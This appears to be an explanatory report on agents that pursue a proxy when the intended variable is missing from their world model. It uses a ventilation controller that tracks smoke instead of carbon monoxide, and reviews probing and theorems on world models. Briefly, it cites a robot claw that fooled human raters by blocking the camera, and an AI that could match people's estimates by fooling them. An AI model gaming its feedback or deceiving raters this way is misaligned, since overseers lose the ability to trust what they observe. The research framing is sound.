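# Pursuing a proxy when the goal's variable is missing from an agent's world model

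## Goals, world models and missing variables

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions to bring about some outcome. An agent's designer usually cares about a particular feature of the world, such as whether the air in a building is safe to breathe. To plan for that feature, the agent has to keep track of it internally. Sometimes it doesn't, and it may then work towards another feature that it does track and that usually goes along with the intended one. It may do this so skilfully that nobody notices a difference for a long time.

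### The parts of an agent

We can split an agent into a world model, an objective and a planner. The world model estimates the current state of the world and predicts how it will respond to actions. The objective scores each predicted outcome. The planner searches for the actions whose predicted outcomes score best.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, call the world model descriptive and the planner normative. The world model approximates how things change under different actions, and the planner picks actions that do well by some objective. They warn that conflating the two makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from bad predictions, a bad objective or a bad search. They count the objective as part of the planner, but this report treats it separately because the failure at issue arises when the objective depends on a variable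 that the world model lacks.

PlaNet, an agent from 2018, shows how the parts fit together. As Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe it, PlaNet learns three things from experience:

- a way of estimating the current state sₜ from past observations and actions
- a transition model p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the next state from the last state and action
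- a reward model p(rₜ | sₜ), which predicts the reward in a given state

At each step, PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, uses the transition model to predict where each one leads, and adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts. It then adjusts its proposals toward the sequences with higher predicted totals. Here the first two items make up the world model, and the reward model is the objective.

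The reward model's only input is sₜ, so if two situations produce the same sₜ inside the agent, they get the same predicted reward, however different they are to the designer.

The same holds for planners that have no reward model. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies two recent world models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, that take their goal from an image. Each model converts camera images into arrays of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change under a sequence of actions. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between the predicted numbers and the numbers for the goal image. It samples 300 sequences, keeps the ones with the smallest distance, and samples again around those, for 30 rounds. A feature of the world that the numbers don't encode has no effect on the score.

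### A ventilation controller

Suppose a designer builds a controller for a building's fans to protect people from carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that nobody can see or smell. Running the fans wastes heat, so they can't stay on all the time. During training, an inspector visits with a gas meter and rates how safe the air is based on its carbon monoxide level. The controller learns from these ratings which outcomes to aim for, but it has only a smoke sensor and a thermometer, not a gas meter.

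A variable is a feature of the world that can take different values. The three that matter here are carbon monoxide (C), smoke (S) and temperature (T). The controller's world model represents only S and T. Those two variables are its ontology, the set of variables and kinds of thing that a world model uses to describe the world. C is the intended variable, the one the designer wants the controller's goal to be about. It is also an unrepresented variable, because no internal state of the controller tracks it in a form the controller can use for planning.

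Even without a gas meter, a controller could have carbon monoxide, C, in its world model as a latent variable, meaning one that it infers from its observations instead of measuring directly. A better controller might infer C from the boiler's age and the colour of its flame. The controller in the example makes no such inference.

Some invented numbers will make the case definite. Rescale each variable so that over the training period its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The correlations in training are then:

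| Pair of variables | Correlation in training |
|---|---|
| C with S | 0.9 |
| C with T | 0.6 |
| S with T | 0.5 |

On this scale, when smoke is one standard deviation above its average, the best straight-line estimate of carbon monoxide is 0.9 standard deviations above its average. Smoke alone accounts for 81% of the variance in carbon monoxide (the square of 0.9), and temperature alone for 36%. The correlations are this high because fires raise all three and caused most of the carbon monoxide in the training period. But a faulty boiler produces carbon monoxide without smoke.

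Smoke and temperature are therefore both proxies for carbon monoxide. A proxy is a variable that correlates with the intended variable in some situations but may not in others.

Training adjusts the controller's objective until its predicted ratings match the inspector's real ones as closely as possible. The objective can depend only on smoke (S) and temperature (T), but it predicts the ratings well because fires are the usual source of gas. The controller learns to keep smoke down, the inspector keeps finding clean air, and the designer installs the system.

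Then the boiler develops a fault. The carbon monoxide level climbs while the smoke sensor reads zero. The controller predicts that the air will stay free of smoke with the fans off, and its objective scores that outcome highly, so the fans stay off. The sensors read accurately, the predictions about smoke come true and the planner finds the action with the best score, so no part of the control system has failed. The boiler fault is a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended variable call for different actions.

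In this report, proxy substitution is the failure in which an agent pursues a proxy because its world model includes the proxy but not the variable its designer intended.

### Wrong objectives and lack of skill

Two better-known failures can look the same to an observer. In one, the agent represents the right variable but has the wrong objective. Suppose the controller has a gas meter and a world model that includes C, but the designer rewards it for low heating bills. It may leave the fans off during a boiler fault even though it accurately predicts the carbon monoxide level. The designer can fix this by changing the reward.

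Ngo and colleagues call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match what the designer actually prefers. They cite a robot claw that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping, so the human supervisors rewarded it by mistake. In the ventilation example, by contrast, the inspector measures the right gas and rates it honestly, and a designer who audited the ratings would find nothing to correct. The controller's learned objective is still wrong because it scores outcomes by smoke and temperature. Rewriting that objective would not help much, since no function of S and T can distinguish a boiler fault from a quiet night.

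The agent may also have the right goal and lack the skill to reach it. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined why goal-image planners fail on short tasks whose goals they can represent. For each failed task, they computed the score the planner would have given a known solution. In PushT, where a pusher must slide a T-shaped block into a marked position, one planner failed 20 of 64 trials. In 17 of those 20, its scoring function ranked the known solution above every recorded candidate, so the search had missed it. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the planners gave their own failing actions scores at least as good as the known solution's.

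The Metaworld result was caused by inaccurate predictions rather than a wrong goal. When Jia and colleagues applied the same scoring to the actual outcomes, it separated successes from failures well, reaching 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On predicted outcomes it reached only 0.54. A planner like that needs a more accurate world model, but its goal doesn't need to change.

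The ventilation controller would fail this check in a different way. If the fans stayed off during the boiler fault, the real outcome would still score high when measured by the controller's own sensors and objective. Neither a longer search nor perfect prediction of smoke and temperature would change the decision.

Real systems can be harder to classify. Zhang and Li ran a similar comparison, measuring how much worse the top-scored plan was than the best one available, on a scale where 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 means picking at random. With JEPA-WM on a maze task, scoring real outcomes instead of predicted ones cut the figure from 0.61 to 0.06. On Push-T (the same block-pushing task), it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so most of the problem there is in how the score compares an outcome with the goal. A missing variable would produce that pattern, but so would a score that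 has the right variables and weights them wrongly. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

Zhang and Li also found that a high success rate is weak evidence about the score. After a wide search on the maze task, the top-scored plan succeeded in 75.7% of episodes and a randomly chosen finalist in 76.9%, yet the complete system, which replans as it goes, succeeded in 91%. Similarly, months of good ratings give the designer of the ventilation controller evidence that the whole system worked in the conditions of those months, but only weak evidence about which variable the objective follows.

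A designer needs to identify which failure has occurred, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Ngo and colleagues point out that a better transition model will usually make an agent more competent in unfamiliar situations, but if its reward model is systematically biased, the agent will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Better smoke forecasts make a ventilation controller better at managing smoke, but to manage carbon monoxide it needs a world model that includes the gas, and then an objective that uses that variable. Adding the variable without retraining the objective would reproduce the first of the familiar failures, because the controller would model the gas but not act to reduce it.

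### Where the question arose

Researchers came to this problem by asking what happens to a goal when an agent's world model changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of its ontology. In one example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not refer to atoms, and the goal is then no longer well defined.

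De Blanc proposed translating the goal using the mapping between the old and new models that best preserves their structure. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and discovers that the corridor has five positions, not four as it had believed. The mapping correctly sent the old right-hand end to the new one. He described the method as ad hoc and as requiring too much computation for large ontologies. He also considered avoiding the problem by having the agent maximize a reward signal, but found this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders care about.

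The best-known version is the diamond-maximizer problem. In *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to design an agent that would create as much diamond as physically possible. He chose diamond because it can be defined precisely as carbon atoms each bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. He also allowed the agent practically unlimited computing power. These assumptions remove the difficulties of specifying complicated human values and computing good plans. In a version that also sets aside puzzles about self-reference and other agents, Yudkowsky thought the main remaining difficulty was probably connecting the goal to a world model whose form nobody knows in advance.

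Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical failure in which programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build an agent to maximize diamond. The agent can only consider hypotheses in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms, and its goal is defined as a count of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The agent then observes quantum phenomena. It cannot conclude that atoms have parts, so its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent then maximizes diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer. Its world model has no variable for the diamonds the programmers meant, so it pursues the nearest thing in the model.

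A commenter on the same page objects that the difficulty is an artifact of the toy example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the goal by hand in a fixed description of the world. The commenter regards that approach as a dead end anyway, and argues that an agent that had learned what a word refers to could keep using what it learned when its physics changed. This is a good objection to treating hand-written goals as the general case, but it doesn't resolve the ventilation example. The controller there learns its objective from accurate ratings and still ends up following smoke, because smoke and temperature were the only variables that learning could connect to the ratings. The difficulty also appears in later work. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to extract a prediction model's knowledge when a future looks good but is actually bad,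 goes through a series of training strategies and arrives at ontology identification as the counterexample to them.

The ventilation case leaves several questions open. When should a variable count as unrepresented, given that it can be missing to different degrees? Would a capable agent fail to learn a variable that its ratings depended on, when learning it would improve its predictions? Can a goal refer to something that the agent does not represent at all? This last question involves the pointers problem, which is how to say what in the world corresponds to a latent variable in someone's model, and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If smoke and temperature can both stand in for carbon monoxide, which does the controller adopt, and what happens to the 0.9 correlation once the controller works hard to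 reduce smoke? When a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal, how often is a missing variable the cause? Could the designer discover the problem before the boiler fails?

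## What it means for a variable to be unrepresented

The ventilation controller had no gas meter, so carbon monoxide was clearly missing from its world model. It is harder to tell whether a trained neural network is missing a variable, because it takes in far more data, and information about the intended variable can be lost at several points between the sensors and the choice of action.

### Four versions of the controller

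Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, separate four properties of an internal state. It can carry information about the world, the information can be relevant to the agent's goals, it can be in a format that the rest of the system is able to process, and the system can actually use it. A state may have some of these properties without the others. Similar distinctions give four versions of the ventilation controller, all of which leave the fans off during a boiler fault:

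- The blind case is the controller as described so far. At any given smoke level and temperature, its two sensors read the same whether the air holds a lot of carbon monoxide or none.
- In the discarded case, the controller also has a camera pointed at the boiler flame, which changes colour when the boiler burns badly. The world model reduces each image to a few numbers that help it predict smoke and temperature, and none of those numbers depends on the flame's colour.
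- In the buried case, the world model stores the rates at which fuel and air enter the boiler, on scales where a clean burn makes the two numbers equal. The boiler gives off carbon monoxide when they differ in either direction. But the objective can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the world model. If there is too much air as often as too little, and by similar amounts, no weighted sum of the two rates tracks the size of the gap between them.
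- The wrong-goal case is the earlier controller that had a gas meter but an objective that rewards low heating bills.

Suppose the designer can't change the world model and can only replace the objective with another of the same kind. This fixes the wrong-goal case, but in the blind, discarded and buried cases none of the available objectives tracks the gas level. The variable therefore counts as missing only in those three cases.

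These three cases of a missing variable differ in how much has to change to fix them. If the sensors don't detect the variable, the agent needs a new sensor before anything else can help. If the world model discards the information, the existing sensors are enough, but the world model needs retraining. If the world model keeps the information in a form too complex for the objective to use, the agent needs only a more flexible objective or a world model that stores the same information more simply.

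Whether a variable is unrepresented depends on the planner and objective as well as the world model. An objective that could square numbers could use the buried variable, so the variable wouldn't be missing for that objective. Baker and colleagues make the same point about usable formats in general. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to do a lot more processing to extract it. Similarly, only someone with the key and the means to use it can recover the original contents of an encrypted file.

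### Three formal tests

X stands for the controller's past and present sensor readings, Z stands for the state of its world model, and C, S and T still stand for carbon monoxide, smoke and temperature.

The first test uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C | Z)

Here H(C) is the uncertainty about the gas level, in bits, and H(C | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. Their difference, I(C; Z), is zero exactly when C and Z are statistically independent. The controller computes Z from X. This computation can make X's information about C easier to use but can't add to it, so I(C; Z) can't exceed I(C; X).

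This test is too easy to pass on its own. For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, so the correlation of 0.9 between smoke and carbon monoxide gives about 1.2 bits. Knowing the smoke reading therefore cuts the typical error of a guess about the gas level by more than half. On the loosest concept of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so the smoke reading would count as representing the gas.

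The test therefore has to hold the proxies fixed. It should measure I(C; Z | S, T), the information Z adds about C when the smoke level S and the temperature T are already known. This is zero in the blind and discarded cases. Estimating it requires data in which the gas level varies while smoke and temperature don't, such as readings from boiler faults and quiet nights. An ordinary training period may contain very little such data.

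The next test is decodability. Z passes if some function f in a limited class F makes f(Z) close to C, again with the proxies held fixed. For an agent, the natural choice of F is the set of functions its own objective can compute. The buried case fails when F contains only weighted sums, but would pass if F also contained the square of the difference between fuel and air.

The last test is to raise the value of C inside the world model, leave the rest alone and watch the fans. In a controller that works as intended, they come on. In the wrong-goal case they stay off, even though the world model contains C and the objective could use it. But the fans coming on doesn't prove that the goal is about C, since a controller built to save money might run them because it predicts a fine for bad air.

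The table sets out the results, counting only information about carbon monoxide beyond what smoke and temperature give.

| Case | In the sensor readings? | In the world model? | Can the objective compute it? | Does raising it turn the fans on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No | No | Nothing to raise |
| Discarded | Yes | No | No | Nothing to raise |
| Buried | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
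| Working controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What probes and interventions can show

A neural network doesn't come with a list of its variables, so researchers look for them with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, high accuracy means that the information is present, while low accuracy means either that it is absent or that the probe is too weak to extract it. Neither result shows whether the network uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered correct answers from the internal states of language models that had given false ones.

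Proxies make successful probes harder to interpret. A probe trained on the blind controller during ordinary months would predict carbon monoxide well, with a correlation of at least 0.9, by reading the smoke level. A designer could conclude that the controller was tracking the gas. During the boiler fault, the probe would indicate clean air, as the smoke sensor does.

A failed probe can be just as misleading. OthelloGPT is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Linear probes, which compute only weighted sums, identified whether a square was black, white or empty with at most about 75% accuracy, compared with 62% from always guessing the most likely state. More complex probes reached 98.7%, so the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World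 Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then reached 99.6%.

They also checked that the network used this information by editing its activations to change a square's owner, then comparing its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. OthelloGPT shows why the decoding class matters. An objective limited to weighted sums could track "my pieces" in this network but would track "black pieces" poorly, because working out the colour also requires combining ownership with whose turn it is.

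Probes and interventions can also give conflicting results within one network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes. When they copied the middle-layer activations at a shape in a two-shape image onto the shape in a one-shape image, the answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes could recover the count only poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations there did not change the answer.

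In images with three or four shapes, copying the middle-layer activations moved the answer towards the right number but often failed to restore the full count. This result doesn't justify concluding that the activations held the count in a hidden code. An internal state can influence behaviour without tracking the variable accurately, so a designer needs evidence of both influence and accurate tracking.

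Another approach is to delete a variable and see what the network can no longer do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work on this method, called amnesic probing, which found that how well a probe reads a property need not match how much the property matters to the task. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, made deletion one of four tests for whether a network has a concept. They trained image classifiers on 18 invented categories with names like "dax", each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of outline. The classifiers largely passed three tests:

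- their labels followed the visual features that defined the categories
- a single detector could recognise a component such as "oval" in categories it had not seen before
- deleting one component mostly left the others intact

The classifiers failed the fourth test, because they still told layouts apart far better than chance after Lovering and Pavlick deleted the layout information that their detector relied on. This could mean that the labels depended on a separate representation of the whole category. But the deletion method removes only information that a linear function can read, and Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that the deletion may have failed.

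Even a clean deletion can mislead, because the rest of the network reacts to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in which later components partly make up for the loss of an earlier one, so the damage looks smaller than the component's normal contribution. In animals, an intervention can instead exaggerate a region's role. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song, but a permanent lesion there causes only a temporary deficit, apparently because the sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting, before intervening, which internal quantities should change and which should not. For the ventilation controller, raising C should change the predicted air quality and the fans but not the predicted smoke.

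The decoding functions also can't be arbitrarily flexible. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat a network as implementing an algorithm when its states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on one have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the other. Philosophers have long worried that loose mappings make such claims trivial. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without restrictions on the mapping, and under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network matches any algorithm. They got a perfect match even for language models with random weights, on the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object.

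Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow. The problem is less severe for agents, because the mapping can be limited to what the agent's own planner and objective can compute. A variable that only a researcher's powerful decoder can extract is of no use to the agent. But when the objective is itself a large network, it may be hard to tell what it can compute, and then the distinction between encoded variables the agent can use and those it can't will be vague.

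Some researchers borrow tests from psychology. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) treats methods developed for animals, infants and patients with brain injuries as tools for assessing AI. It also argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, a model that passes a test designed for infants may still lack other abilities that a child who passes it would have.

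### A simulated forest, depression and a frog

*A Test Suite for Concepts* recommends checking theories of concepts against concrete examples, the way programmers run test cases, and offers a list ranging from a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness. Three well-known examples are hard cases for the definition of an unrepresented variable.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gives the example of a world model that simulates a forest molecule by molecule. The model contains all the information about the trees and can predict anything they will do, but it has no variable for "tree". Wentworth says the trees are embedded in the model in a complicated way. To use trees as a target, someone would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules count as a tree.

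This is an extreme form of the buried case. The simulation passes the information test perfectly but fails the decodability test for any simple class of functions. The result also depends on the variable. An objective that can count an atom's neighbours could identify Yudkowsky's diamond in the same simulation without a separate variable for it, but an objective that simple could not identify a tree. Wentworth contrasts the simulation with real neural networks, where a single unit or direction in the activations often corresponds to "tree". The molecule simulation is therefore good evidence that prediction doesn't guarantee a usable variable, but weak evidence about what trained systems usually contain.

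Many psychologists think depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other, though Demski notes in *The Pointers Problem*, a commentary on Wentworth's post of the same title, that people talk about it as if it were one latent variable behind a person's symptoms. Demski imagines an AI that models all of those phenomena and the links between them but has no variable for depression.

Whether this AI lacks the variable depends on what people mean by "depression". If depression is a summary of the cluster, such as how many of the symptoms a person has and how severe they are, then a simple function of the AI's state gives it. Depression would then count as represented, because the definition doesn't require a separate internal variable for each human word. But someone who believes in depression as a latent variable thinks there is a further fact, which could in principle differ between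 two people with the same symptoms. Nothing in the AI tracks that fact. If the psychologists are right, no such fact exists, and the tests can't be applied because they compare the agent's state with the variable's true value.

For cases like this, Demski proposes that the AI tracks depression if, according to people's own model of the world, its estimates reliably correlate with the true value. The estimates are compared with the true value because an AI could match people's estimates by fooling them. This extends the definition to variables that exist only in someone's model, but whether the AI tracks such a variable then depends on that person's beliefs. The proposal leaves open what the AI should do if it has no counterpart for the variable.

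The oldest of the three examples is the frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its natural surroundings, this usually gets it fed. Philosophers disagree about what the frog's visual state represents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* lays out the main positions. Teleological theories hold that what a mental state is about depends on biological functions, usually on what natural selection or a similar process selected for. Millikan focuses on the systems that use the visual state, and argues that it means "frog food" because striking helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. Neander focuses on the system that produces the state, and argues that it means "something small, dark and moving". The frog's eyes and brain have never responded to nutritional value, so evolution can't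 have selected them for doing so.

Fodor objected that if flies and small, dark, moving things always occur together in the frog's habitat, selection can't favour detecting one over the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping helped animals survive. That doesn't settle the frog's case, because detecting something small and dark contributed to survival, and so did getting fed. Dennett sees no harm in leaving the content of the frog's representation indeterminate.

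The same dispute arises over the ventilation controller. Training made the objective depend on smoke because smoke matched the inspector's ratings of carbon monoxide. Following Millikan, one could say that the smoke state is about carbon monoxide and misrepresents it during the boiler fault. The controller would then have a variable for the gas, but with the wrong value. Following Neander, the state is about smoke and is accurate. Some theorists want failures to come from misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) attributes this motivation to Harding, whose criteria for representation include one on misrepresentation, and argues that the criterion is unnecessary. The controller supports that argument on Neander's reading, since it fails without misrepresenting anything.

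The definition of an unrepresented variable avoids this choice because it depends on what a state tracks. Baker and colleagues mention studies purporting to show that frogs strike at cardboard cutouts with the shape and movement of worms just as they strike at worms. If the frog's internal state is also the same in both situations, then nutritional value is unrepresented, whichever philosopher is right about the state's content. But this verdict depends on which situations are included. In a world with no cutouts, where small dark things were always food, there would be no pair of situations to compare.

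The philosopher Pietroski's story about an imaginary species, the kimu, shows why tracking is the more useful idea here. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives them an internal state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. They climb a hill every morning to see red, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents the absence of snorf. But Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. This is a distinguishing situation, like the boiler fault, and we can predict what the kimu will do in it only if we know that their internal state tracks red.

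## Whether a capable agent would lack the variable

The ventilation controller has two sensors and one task, so its lack of a variable for carbon monoxide isn't surprising. A more capable agent might seem certain to have one. If boiler faults and quiet nights call for different actions, an agent that handles both well must be able to tell them apart. More generally, when success depends on a variable, a successful agent has an internal state that tracks it.

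Versions of this argument go back at least to Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970). People often quote it as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, a fixed rule for what to do in each state. Calling that rule a model is a matter of interpretation.

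### Competence across many goals

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and observes the whole state.

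The simplest goals are to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these in a fixed order, or give the agent a choice between two chains. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

A world model, in this theorem, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues showed how to compute such an estimate, P̂, from nothing but the agent's choices. For n greater than 1, its error satisfies

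|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on either-or goals, where the agent can pursue only one of two options. A competent agent will tend to choose the option that is more likely to succeed, so we can infer something about the odds from its choice. Suppose a controller sends a signal to a damper that opens only some of the time. Its goal is either to press button A and have the damper open at most k times in 100 tries, or to press button B and have it open more than k times. For small k, a competent controller presses B. If it switches to A when k reaches about 80, the damper must open about 80% of the time. The error bound has the same form as the standard error of a proportion measured over n − 1 trials, as we'd expect from this kind of procedure.

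The agent doesn't have to be very reliable, because for any δ below 1 the error shrinks towards zero as n grows. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. That error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

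The bound is weak for rare events, such as a boiler fault. For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of depth 101, it guarantees an estimate within about 7.5 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50%. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the guaranteed error is about 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself, so a world model in which the event never happened would satisfy the bound. To guarantee an error of less than half the true probability, the agent would need the same failure rate on goals nearly 9,000 sub-goals deep. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent with limited depth or some failures need not learn low-probability transitions.

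They also proved that the result fails for myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. An agent can be optimal for every such goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. The ventilation controller is nearly myopic if it only compares how the air would be a moment from now with the fans on and with them off.

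The theorem assumes that the agent observes everything, which is its most important limit when a variable is missing. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with partial observations would have to learn about latent variables to be equally flexible. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the blind controller, whose sensors don't respond to carbon monoxide at all. It is more relevant to the controller that discards information about the flame's colour. If that controller could also achieve a wide range of goals involving the flame, it would have to keep the information. But it has only one goal, and it can do well at that goal throughout a training period without the information.

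The theorem also shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. An outsider might extract a probability by presenting the agent with hundreds of either-or goals, even though that probability is not available to the agent's objective.

Richens and Everitt had already proved in 2024 that an agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that this takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a fixed environment. An agent can plan perfectly with the joint probabilities of two variables without knowing which one causes the other. The boiler fault changes the environment because it breaks the usual link between smoke and gas. So success at many goals during training would be weaker evidence about the controller's behaviour in a fault than success across many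 different buildings.

### Hidden conditions that call for different actions

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that face a hidden variable. At the start of each episode, the agent enters one of several domains, and its actions have different effects in each. The agent isn't told which domain it is in, so it has to work that out from experience and remember the answer.

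Their theorem concerns two domains that share an observed state where the agent must act differently. Every near-optimal policy has to reach that state with probability at least ρ, by time T at the latest. The good actions there must form two sets with no action in common, one for each domain, and every good action must be better than all the others by at least some gap g. Now suppose the agent's expected score is within ε of the best possible in every domain, and

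ε < ½ · ρ · γᵀ · g

where γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. Then the agent's memory on reaching the shared state can't have the same distribution in both domains.

The agent chooses its action from its memory and its goal, so the same memories would lead to the same mix of actions. No single mix can put most of its probability on each of two sets that don't overlap. The theorem also gives a minimum difference between the memories. With ρ = 0.5, γᵀ = 0.9 and g = 1, the threshold for ε is 0.225. If both visits come at time T, an agent within 0.09 of the optimum must have memories at least 0.6 apart on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

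Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. In half the domains, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory reached the right end in only 19% of episodes, less than the 50% it would get by committing to a guess, because the conflicting training signals often left it wandering at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88%. A probe of their internal states couldn't identify the domain on their first visit to the fork (48% accuracy), but it was at least 97% accurate after they had entered an arm and returned.

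This result applies quite directly to carbon monoxide. The two domains are a sound boiler and a faulty one, and the shared state is a building with no smoke and a normal temperature. The fans should run if the boiler is faulty and stay off to save heat if it is sound. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both domains must therefore remember something that distinguishes them.

In a fire, by contrast, the fans should run whether or not the fire has produced much carbon monoxide, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish the two cases. Yamin and colleagues note that if the sets of near-optimal actions overlap, one shared action may work in both domains, and their theorem then doesn't require the agent's memory to differ between them. The same would be true of the boiler example if heating were cheap. The controller could run its fans every night at almost no cost, and it would protect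 people from the gas without having a variable for it.

The theorem also requires the agent to do well in every domain separately, but training usually rewards average performance. Suppose a controller loses one point when it ignores a boiler fault, and a fault occurs on one night in a thousand. A controller that ignores every fault loses an average of 0.001 points per night, which may be too little for training to correct. The theorem does not apply to this controller because it loses the whole point on nights with a fault.

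Even when the theorem applies, competence in a set of situations guarantees only that the agent's memory makes the distinctions those situations require, so the variable in memory need not be carbon monoxide. A controller with a microphone could separate the two domains by remembering whether the boiler had started to rumble. This would be a better proxy than smoke, and the controller would handle boiler faults correctly, but it would leave the fans off if a blocked chimney filled the building with gas while the boiler sounded normal.

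### How training can drop a variable

Both theorems show what an agent must have learned if it performs well enough, but not that training will produce such an agent. Training can leave a variable out in several ways.

The simplest reason a capable agent might lack the variable is a lack of evidence. In ForkWorld, an agent at the fork for the first time can't know which domain it is in, but it can find out by trying an arm. The blind controller can't run a test like this, because nothing it does makes carbon monoxide show up in the smoke level or the temperature.

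A variable can also leave traces in the observations without being useful for prediction. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in networks trained to predict moves in Othello. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, so a network that only has to produce a legal next move doesn't need to tell them apart. To test whether the networks told such boards apart, Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained each network further on a small set of labelled games, and checked how it labelled the rest.

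Vafa and colleagues tried five network designs, and in all of them, training on Othello games made the networks less likely to give different boards different labels. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.62 with the Othello training and 0.84 without it. The networks were especially likely to give the same label to boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong but still drew a board with the correct legal moves.

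This finding does not necessarily conflict with the success of linear probes on OthelloGPT. The studies used different networks, and Vafa and colleagues looked at which distinctions a network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples. A network can contain the full board and still generalize as if only the legal moves mattered. How a network generalizes is often more relevant to proxy substitution than what it contains, because an agent may have to learn its objective from a small number of ratings.

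Finally, a variable can be predictable but have no effect on reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal reason for leaving such variables out. When an agent plans, it repeatedly updates its estimate v of how good each state is. For a policy π, the update is

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

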